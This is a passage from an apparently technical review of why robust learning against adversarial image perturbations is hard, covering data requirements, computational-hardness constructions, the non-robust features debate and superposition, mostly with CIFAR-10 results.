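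The theorem shows that the data needed for robustness can grow with dimension even when accuracy is easy to learn, but it can't be used to calculate how much data CIFAR-10 requires. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of the proofs rely on similarly simple distributions. The result with 300 million images therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of data, but it makes the number of images a less plausible main obstacle today.

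### How many examples are enough in principle

Bubeck and colleagues argued that a shortage of data cannot be too severe. Suppose that a robust classifier exists and belongs to a known, finite family *F*. More precisely, for every version of the task that might occur, some member of *F* has a robust error of at most δ on each class. The learner computes the robust error of every member of *F* on the training examples and keeps the one with the lowest. With probability of at least two thirds, its robust error on new data is at most δ + δ′, provided that the number of examples from each class is at least

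$$n = C\,\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|F|$$

where *C* is a constant and |*F*| is the number of classifiers in the family. A bad classifier can look good on a few examples by luck, but the chance of this falls exponentially as examples are added. That is why *n* grows only with the logarithm of the family's size.

The task with two noisy classes has about 2<sup>*d*</sup> possible centres, so the logarithm is proportional to *d*. If *d* is 3,072, δ and δ′ are both 1%, and *C* is 1, the formula gives about 430,000 examples per class. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result, because a number proportional to *d* is larger than one proportional to √*d*. By "relatively few" examples, Bubeck and colleagues mean a number that does not grow exponentially with the dimension.

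The result also extends to infinite families in which a neural network generates each class's data. The logarithm then becomes roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, times a smaller factor. For a generator with a million weights and ten layers, the bound is about 25 billion examples, again ignoring constants. The true requirement could be far lower, but the bound does not guarantee that 50,000 images are enough. Nobody could carry out the search either, because even the simpler task would require testing 2<sup>3,072</sup> classifiers.

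In 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* independently proved that, for the hardest possible data, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. If some classifier in the family being learned is perfectly robust, the number needed is proportional to the family's VC dimension divided by the permitted error. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family's classifiers can label in every possible combination. The best earlier bound could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

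This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result because the two make different comparisons. Classifiers that add up 3,072 weighted numbers have a VC dimension of 3,072, so in the worst case even ordinary learning takes thousands of examples. Ordinary learning on the task with two noisy classes takes far fewer, but much of that advantage disappears when the classifier must also be robust. The same might be true of photographs, since ordinary networks learn to classify them well from relatively few examples.

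The new proofs also raise doubts about adversarial training. Both methods train many robust models on random samples of the data and let them vote. Montasser cites an earlier theorem that, for some families, no method that outputs a single member of the family can succeed, however many examples it has. Part of the 50-point gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from adversarial training, which outputs a single model. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying such votes with adversarially trained networks, which are known to get worse on new images if training continues for too long. Voting may require too many models to be practical, because Montasser also proved that for some families the number of models must grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

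### Adding images without labels

Collecting labelled images is expensive, but robustness mostly requires that a prediction stay the same when the image changes slightly, which can be checked without knowing the correct label. Several groups independently used this idea in 2019. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the extra examples need no labels in the task with two noisy classes. A learner can build a rough classifier from the few labelled examples, use it to guess the remaining labels, and average all the examples using those labels. The guesses are often wrong, but enough are right for the average to point towards the true centre. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* reached a similar conclusion with a different procedure.

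Carmon and colleagues then tried the idea on CIFAR-10. They took 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, using a classifier to pick those most like the ten classes. They removed any close to test images. An ordinary network guessed labels for the extra images, and a second network trained adversarially on all 550,000 images. For comparison they used TRADES, the strongest earlier form of adversarial training, which penalises the network when its output changes under attack. On SVHN they hid the labels of 531,000 images to measure how much the labels helped.

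| Dataset | Labelled images | Images without labels | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | none | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 62.5% |
| SVHN | 73,000 | none | 75.3% |
| SVHN | 73,000 | 531,000 | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 604,000 | none | 86.4% |

(The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN.)

On SVHN, the true labels added less than half a point to the gain from the images alone. On CIFAR-10, training on eleven times as many images cut robust error by about a sixth, and the first 100,000 added images accounted for roughly half of that gain. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images helped only when combined with adversarial training.

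Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found the same pattern with fewer labels. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%. Against a stronger attack, adding 200,000 web images to the full training set improved on TRADES by less than a percentage point with a network of the same size. With a network about three times as deep, the improvement was nearly four points, to 56.3%. Adding 500,000 web images gave a worse result than adding none, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to the many irrelevant images in the larger set.

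They also noticed that networks trained on these larger sets had low robust accuracy even on their own training images. A year earlier, Schmidt and colleagues' network had fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly. Adding data had eased the data shortage, but the networks were now too small for the task.

The field acted fairly quickly on the finding about data, and four groups had working methods within about a year of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues. They could have started somewhat earlier, since the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 already had near-perfect robust accuracy on its training images, and the web collection dated from 2008. Schmidt and colleagues observed that most earlier work had assumed the standard training set was large enough. That assumption may have set the field back by about two years and a few points of robust accuracy.

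## Classification tasks where robust learning takes exponential computation

Even with enough images, finding a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 could take more computation than anyone has. In the paper that listed the four possibilities, Bubeck and colleagues argued for this one by constructing a task with this problem. An ordinary classifier for the task is easy to learn. A robust one exists, and about *d* examples contain enough information to identify it, where *d* is the number of input values. But no algorithm from a very broad class can find it in a reasonable time.

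### Learning from averages

The broad class is statistical query algorithms, which never look at individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function that turns an example and its label into a number between 0 and 1, and receives the average of that number over the whole population, correct to within a tolerance τ. It then chooses the next function, and so on. For example, it might request the average brightness of the top-left pixel in pictures of cats. A real learner can answer queries approximately by averaging over a sample. Answering *T* queries takes roughly *T*/τ² examples, so a thousand queries at a tolerance of 0.01 take about ten million examples.

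Gradient-based training fits this description. Each step needs the gradient of the average loss, which is the average of the gradients for single examples. This takes about one query per weight, or about a million queries per step for a network with a million weights, and the answers are estimated from batches of training images. Adversarial training also fits, because PGD computes its attack on an image from that image, its label and the current weights. A classifier that compares each new input with its nearest stored examples does not fit, although Bubeck and colleagues expect it to fail on their task as well.

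### Two combs hidden in noise

The construction starts from two ways of drawing a single number, one for each class. In a small version, the first class is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The second is 0 two thirds of the time, and otherwise −√3 or √3 with equal probability. In both classes, the first three moments (the averages of the number, its square and its cube) are 0, 1 and 0, the same as for a standard normal distribution. A query about any of these moments therefore can't separate the classes, although anyone who sees the numbers can. A query about the fourth moment can separate them, because it is 1 in the first class and 3 in the second.

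With more values in each class, both can match the normal distribution on as many moments as the designer likes, while the values of one class still fall in the gaps between the values of the other. Bubeck and colleagues also blur each value a little, so each distribution looks like a comb with rounded teeth. They then hide the combs:

1. Choose *k* perpendicular directions at random in a space of *d* dimensions, with *k* much smaller than *d*.
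2. For each example, draw its position along each of these directions from the comb for its class.
3. Draw its position along every other direction from a normal distribution, the same one for both classes.
4. Attach one more number, which is 0 for the first class and a small value ρ for the second.

An ordinary learner needs only the attached number to classify an example. An attacker whose budget exceeds ρ can overwrite that number, leaving only the combs to distinguish the classes. Someone who knew the hidden directions could still classify the example by checking which comb most of its *k* positions match. To fool that classifier, the attacker must move many positions from one comb to the other, which takes a change of length about √(*k*/*m*), where *m* is the number of matching moments.

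The learner doesn't know the hidden directions, and along almost any other direction the data look normally distributed. The number of nearly perpendicular placements of the hidden directions grows exponentially with a power of *d*, and each query can detect the combs in only a tiny fraction of these placements. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a robust learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if every answer is correct to within an exponentially small tolerance.

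The proof rests on no unproved assumption, but it covers only algorithms that get information about the data through statistical queries, with unlimited computation allowed between queries. An algorithm outside this model might succeed. For example, Gaussian elimination efficiently solves systems of linear equations over finite fields, which statistical queries can't. In 2018 these systems were the only known exceptions of this kind. The result is also limited because the robust classifier tolerates only changes of roughly constant length. A typical example has length √*d*, so the tolerated change becomes tiny relative to the example as *d* grows.

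### Tasks built from ciphers

Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) addressed both weaknesses but required an assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random bit string into a longer one that no polynomial-time program can tell from a truly random string. (A polynomial-time program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.) In the paper's task, one class consists of random strings and the other of the generator's outputs. If the generator turns *n*/2 bits into *n*, at most one *n*-bit string in 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> is an output. A random string is then almost certainly far from every output, so in principle a robust classifier exists.

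With an ordinary generator, no feasible program could run that classifier. The original list of four possibilities did not include this case. The researchers therefore used a generator with a trapdoor. Its outputs depend on the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can recognise the outputs quickly, but a learner who sees only examples cannot if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This assumption, a standard one in cryptography, concerns arithmetic with such products. As before, attaching a number that reveals the label makes the ordinary task easy.

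Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that this approach is feasible only if the attacker can flip a small, fixed number of bits. The trapdoor works only on exact outputs, so after an attack the classifier has to try undoing every possible change. They fixed this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can restore a damaged message. In their version, each example encodes a random string *x* followed by one bit. For the first class that bit is *F*(*x*), where *F* is a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key, and for the second class it is the opposite bit. A classifier with the key decodes the message, computes *F*(*x*) and compares it with the decoded bit, which still works if an attacker flips an eighth of the bits. Without the key, no efficient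 learner does better than guessing once the attacker has erased the giveaway bit.

This version assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography depends on that assumption. Another task from the same paper assumes that learning parity with noise, the problem of decoding noisy random codes, is hard. In that task, a learner can learn to generate new examples of both classes but still can't learn to classify them robustly. A good image generator, like the one that produced the 300 million extra CIFAR-10 images, therefore doesn't guarantee that robust learning is feasible.

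### What it would mean for photographs to be this hard

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a robust classifier exists for some task, but an efficient attacker can alter the examples so that no efficiently learned classifier can classify them correctly. The altered examples of the two classes then come from very different distributions that no efficient program can tell apart, and by a known theorem, any such pair can be turned into a one-way function. Some tasks of this kind would also give a weak form of public-key encryption, and Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if pictures of everyday objects did. They suggest that for natural tasks an efficient robust learner exists and researchers "just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet".

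The argument is narrower than it seems, as they acknowledge. It requires a single attacker who defeats every learner with the same changes. The attacker on CIFAR-10 computes new changes for each network from its weights, so images could be hard to learn robustly without yielding any cryptography. "Efficient" means only polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm can still need far more computation than anyone has.

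### Checking a network is a different problem

Another hardness result that people often cite is about checking whether a given network is robust. Most image networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Each unit is either on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, and an exact check may have to rule out many of them. *Reluplex* (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Its program did verify some robustness properties of 300-unit networks for a prototype drone collision-avoidance system, but *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that checking a single input could take a few hours. *Complexity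 of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Networks* (2024) extended the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer and one output.

These theorems don't imply that a robust network is hard to learn. A learner can choose a network whose robustness is easy to check, such as a linear classifier, and a network that nobody can check may still be robust. The theorems also concern only worst-case networks. By the same result, finding an adversarial example for such networks is NP-hard, yet attackers routinely find them for real networks.

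### Linear classifiers and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) point out in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* that the tasks built from combs and ciphers are artificial. They instead studied linear classifiers, which people use in practice. If some linear classifier resists every attack on the data, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one that does. The problem is harder when even the best linear classifier makes some errors.

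For that case, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), by the same three researchers, had already shown that the running time of any learner that outputs a linear classifier must grow almost exponentially in 1/γ², where γ is the straight-line budget. For the l-infinity budget used on CIFAR-10, the 2020 paper gave an algorithm whose running time is roughly *d* raised to a multiple of 1/γ², and proved that no learner that outputs a linear classifier can achieve an exponent of lower order.

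Both lower bounds depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger variant called Gap-ETH. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some constant *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated algorithm, and its rival Anthropic followed with a second refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Because Gap-ETH implies the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it is also false.

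| Hard problem | Learners it rules out | Unproved assumption | State of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden combs | Efficient statistical query algorithms | None | Not needed |
| Generator with a trapdoor | All polynomial-time learners | Quadratic residuosity | Standing |
| Secret function with a code | All polynomial-time learners | One-way functions exist | Standing |
| Noisy random codes | All polynomial-time learners | Learning parity with noise is hard | Standing |
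| Linear classifiers, 2019 | Fast learners that output a linear classifier | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |
| Linear classifiers, 2020 | Fast learners that output a linear classifier | Gap-ETH | Refuted |

(Standing means that no published work has refuted the assumption.)

This matters because the two results left without a proof were the ones about a natural family, linear classifiers. Lance Fortnow points out in a blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), that refuting the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The lower bounds for linear classifiers may still be true, but they need another proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) is part of an effort to re-prove such bounds from a weaker hypothesis.

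OpenAI's algorithm also brings no speedup in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. The algorithm doesn't contradict the cryptographic assumptions, because they need only rule out polynomial-time algorithms and it is still far slower than polynomial time.

### Bell-shaped data make robustness cheap

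The most important recent result points the other way. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, assume that inputs follow a standard normal distribution, with no restriction on the labels. They compare their learner with every classifier that keeps most inputs away from its boundary. More precisely, for every distance *r*, at most a share *Kr* of inputs may lie within *r* of the border between the labels. An older method could match the accuracy of the best such classifier, but its own output might have a border close to a large share of the inputs. The new algorithm comes within ε of the best accuracy and also keeps the share of inputs near the border to a constant times *Kr*. When *Kr* is no larger than about ε, its running time is roughly

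$$d^{\,K^2/\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Statistical query algorithms already need about that long to match the accuracy alone.

The method is a version of adversarial training with a guarantee. It fits a polynomial to the labels, and the goal is to keep the polynomial's highest and lowest values within distance *r* of each input close together. Computing those values is NP-hard, so Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial an extra input *a* and require its slope in *a* to be at least as large as its slope in any direction of the original input *x*. Moving *x* by a distance *r* can then raise the output no more than raising *a* by *r* does. The values at *a* = *r* and *a* = −*r* therefore bound the outputs an attacker could produce, and the algorithm can compute both. It enforces the slope condition only on average, and smooths the polynomial afterwards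 to make the bounds reliable. Robust learning can therefore take hardly more computation than ordinary learning even when the inner problem of adversarial training is intractable.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about hidden combs, whose data match many moments of a normal distribution without being normal. Lange and colleagues also compare the computation needed for the hardest labels in a large family, where ordinary learning is already slow, but an ordinary learner can read the label in the comb task directly.

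Neither running time is practical. For *K* = 1, ε = 0.1 and 3,072 inputs, the formula gives about 10<sup>349</sup> steps, ignoring constants. Ordinary networks classify photographs very well, even though the matching lower bound suggests that ordinary learning is equally impractical in the worst case. Real images must therefore have structure that these worst cases leave out, and that structure might help robust learning too.

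### Smooth fitting needs larger networks

Computation also depends on the size of the network. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a network may need far more weights to fit its training data smoothly than just to fit it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A small constant means small changes to the input have small effects on the output.

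Suppose that *n* training examples have *d* values each, that a network has *p* weights, and that the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the network's average squared error on the training set is below σ² by an amount η, so that it has partly memorised the noise, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the labels takes about *n* weights, but at that size the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √*d*. Bringing it down to a constant takes about *nd* weights.

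The proof is a counting argument. In a concentrated space, a function with Lipschitz constant *L* is nearly constant over almost all inputs, so the chance that it fits *n* random labels is at most about e<sup>−*nd*/*L*²</sup>. A family must therefore contain at least about e<sup>*nd*/*L*²</sup> functions for one of them to be likely to fit. A network with *p* weights can represent only about e<sup>*p*</sup> noticeably different functions, so *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*².

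Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Each image has 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer independent ways. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula requires one to ten million weights. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger photographs, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion weights, while robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

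The law assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, a strong form of concentration of measure, but it assumes nothing about computation. The half-space search by Prescott and colleagues found large sets of CIFAR-10 images that hardly grow when expanded, so isoperimetry almost certainly fails for those images with *d* at 3,072, though it might hold with a much smaller effective dimension. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that for general distributions a number of weights proportional to *n* may be enough. The law also doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it memorises noise. Where the law does apply, making the network much larger removes the obstacle.

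### Do photographs resemble the hard tasks?

The case for computational hardness is strongest for the methods researchers use. Adversarial training is essentially a statistical query algorithm, and Bubeck and colleagues proved without any assumption that such algorithms can fail completely on a task that has a robust solution and plenty of data. If photographs contained patterns hidden in the same way, better tests and incentives would not have helped anyone train a robust network with gradients. The cryptographic tasks make it unlikely that a better learning algorithm could always avoid the problem.

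But nobody has shown that photographs are like this. Bubeck and colleagues call this the most important open question for their thesis, and one that is hard even to state because there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images looks like. In the known hard tasks, an efficient learner can do no better than guess once the attacker has removed the giveaway. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, guessing gets 10% of images right and the best adversarially trained network gets about 75% right under attack, so gradient training evidently finds many robust patterns in photographs.

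A milder kind of hardness could still account for the remaining errors if robust patterns are easy to find in some images and hard to find in others. No theorem describes such a mixture for images, so we can't use the hardness results to determine how much of the gap is computational. An extreme barrier would probably look like the task with the combs, where extra computing power barely helps until the amount becomes exponential. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by 28 points since 2018, which is hard to reconcile with such a barrier.

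## Predictive features that small perturbations can reverse

In the tasks built from combs and ciphers, ordinary training produces a model that relies on a number that reveals the label but is small enough for an attacker to overwrite. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain many patterns of this kind, too faint for people to notice. When an attacker makes a network label a cat as a deer, the network may be responding to faint patterns that occur more often in pictures of deer. If so, fixing faults in the network would not make it robust, because any training method that rewards accuracy alone will pick up those patterns.

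To make the claim precise, they define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if its average agreement with the label is positive:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement stays positive after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

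$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse it with a small perturbation.

### Learning from wrongly labelled pictures

The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain anything that helps to classify ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 it went like this:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, pick a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
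3. Use PGD to alter the image until the network assigns it to the target class. The change may have a straight-line length of at most 0.5, which is about 2/255 per colour value if spread evenly.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Yet a network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets. A network trained on the original data got 95.3% right, and guessing would get 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine groups of animals, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets.

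The 43.7% result is more informative because everything visible in that version points to the wrong answer. A network that learned what the pictures show would call every cat a deer and score close to zero, so the correct answers must have come from the faint changes.

This also suggests that adversarial examples fool networks other than the one they target because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

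### Taking the fragile patterns out

A companion experiment tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, the researchers started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the training image. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label. The adjusted image should contain the features that the robust network uses, while any other features come from the unrelated image and don't predict the label. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way using an ordinary network.

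| Training data | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

So ordinary training can produce some robustness when the data contain mostly robust features. This is evidence that the data matter, but the method can't replace adversarial training because it requires a robust network produced by adversarial training.

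Much of the robustness also disappears under stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust data and used AutoAttack to test networks trained on it. Robust accuracy was about 12% with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, half the usual size.

### Bugs as well as features

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several comments on the paper that the online journal Distill published, tested whether robust features had leaked into the relabelled images. With random targets, the visible content no longer predicts the label, so a network could learn from even a faint trace of a robust feature from the target class. A simple classifier trained on ten provably robust features of these images got 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, so robust features could explain a fair part of the 63.3%. The same kind of classifier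 trained on the next-class images got 6.8% right, which is worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%.

Wallace suggested in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that the second network was copying the first through its labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the result also held when the two networks had different designs, so the second could not be copying the first one's weights. If it was copying features, those features had to work on ordinary images, which was their original claim.

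*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushes an image towards the target class for one network while keeping ten other networks on the correct label. With a budget of 8/255, it fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, whereas PGD attacks transferred 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when PGD images were used.

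He also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data allow a robust classifier. In his example, one class consists of all-black images and the other of all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.9 in each pixel. A network trained on 10,000 examples was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image.

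Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Better training might remove the bugs but not the features. Even with every bug removed, a network that still relies on fragile features would gain little robust accuracy.

The definition of a non-robust feature is less secure. Nakkiran called it vacuous, because adding a fragile but meaningless component to any robust feature produces one that counts as useful and non-robust. Goh (2019) constructed such features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows them, but pointed out that such features can't explain the experiment. An attack on one would change only its meaningless part, and a network trained on the next-class images would then learn to give wrong answers.

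### Shortcuts and crowded networks

Li and colleagues accepted that non-robust features help a network trained on labels, but doubted that they carry information about the images themselves. They tested three methods that learn without labels: matching different crops of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.79 with every method for data built from robust features, but fell as low as 0.31 for data built from non-robust features, which had worked well when the network learned from labels. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

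They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This narrows the original claim but gives little support to the idea that a different training method would solve the problem. Networks trained without labels on ordinary images also had almost no robust accuracy, so they presumably have weaknesses of their own.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers first proposed superposition to account for neurons that respond to several features. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty others. On an ordinary image, few of the fifty are active, so they barely change the first feature. An attacker who increases each of the fifty by 0.2 raises the first by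 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, which may be enough to change the label.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Making each feature rarer increased superposition, and the networks mostly became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can control superposition in full-sized image networks, so there they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on small networks using only the overlaps between features. The changes that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as this predicted attack, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect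 match. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

The two accounts fit together fairly well. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. On average, the features its networks dropped overlapped more with others than the features they kept. But if superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, a robust network would have to be larger to store the same number of features, because a network can store fewer features without overlap. Gorton and Lewis suggest this is one reason adversarial training is so difficult. It would be another form of intrinsic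 hardness, but the evidence from full-sized networks is still limited.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile features help with prediction, giving them up should reduce accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for one task this loss is unavoidable, however much data the learner has. In this task, each input contains one strong number, which equals the label (1 or −1) with probability *p*, and *d* weak numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η times the label and variance 1.

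With *p* at 0.95 and *d* at 3,072, it is enough for η to be about 0.05. Each weak number is then almost useless, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. The strong number alone gives it 95% of the time. An attacker who can move every number by 2η, or about 0.11, can make the weak numbers look exactly as they would in the other class, but can't change the sign of the strong one. The theorem states that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

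$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. Roughly, the argument is that the strong number indicates the wrong class in 5% of ordinary inputs. The classifier errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it gets at most a fifth of these conflicting inputs wrong and follows the weak numbers on the rest. In the other 95% of inputs, the strong number is correct, but the attacker reverses the weak numbers, which makes these inputs indistinguishable from conflicting inputs of the other class. The classifier still follows the weak numbers at least four times in five, so it now gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, or 19%. The remaining 5% of inputs don't raise this limit. A classifier that uses only the strong number scores 95% with or without the attack.

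Tsipras and colleagues say themselves that the proof depends on a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. After the attack, the weak numbers are such strong evidence for the wrong class that even someone who knew the exact distributions would choose it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) objected in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that such inputs are not proper adversarial examples by their definition.

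Yang and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 is different because its classes are much farther apart than the perturbation budget. If a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, accuracy and robustness need not conflict. The loss of clean accuracy in today's robust networks would then come from limited data or imperfect training. Their experiments give this some support. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

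Accuracy and robustness can still conflict in practice even when they are compatible in principle. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a network may rely on fragile features even if a perfect classifier exists, and will lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them. To recover that accuracy, the network must learn the robust features better, which may take far more data.

### One tiny feature and many large ones

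In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a task where the extra data needed for robustness are infeasible to collect. Each input has *d* numbers. All but the last are randomly 1 or −1, and a fixed table assigns a label to every combination of them. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label.

An ordinary learner reads the sign of the last number and is always right. A robust classifier also exists. It ignores the last number and looks up the others in the table, which works because small changes can't disguise them. But a learner has to discover the table from examples, and if the entries are random, it can't use the combinations it has seen to predict the others. For 50,000 examples, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 22 large numbers, which have about 4.2 million combinations, so the learner has seen at most 1.2% of them.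 Once an attacker sets the last number to zero, the learner must guess on the combinations it hasn't seen, so its robust accuracy is below 51%.

Here the information is missing, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help. In the task studied by Schmidt and colleagues, the amount of data needed for robustness grew only with the square root of *d*, but here it grows exponentially. This doesn't contradict the bound of Bubeck and colleagues, which depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. With *k* large numbers there are 2<sup>2<sup>*k*</sup></sup> possible tables, and the logarithm of that number is still exponential in *k*.

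Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are always enough to learn a robust classifier if one exists and the inputs lie within fixed limits. A learner can then give each new input the label of its nearest training example. For CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, the number of examples proven to be enough has about 3,700 digits.

### Small directions in CIFAR-10

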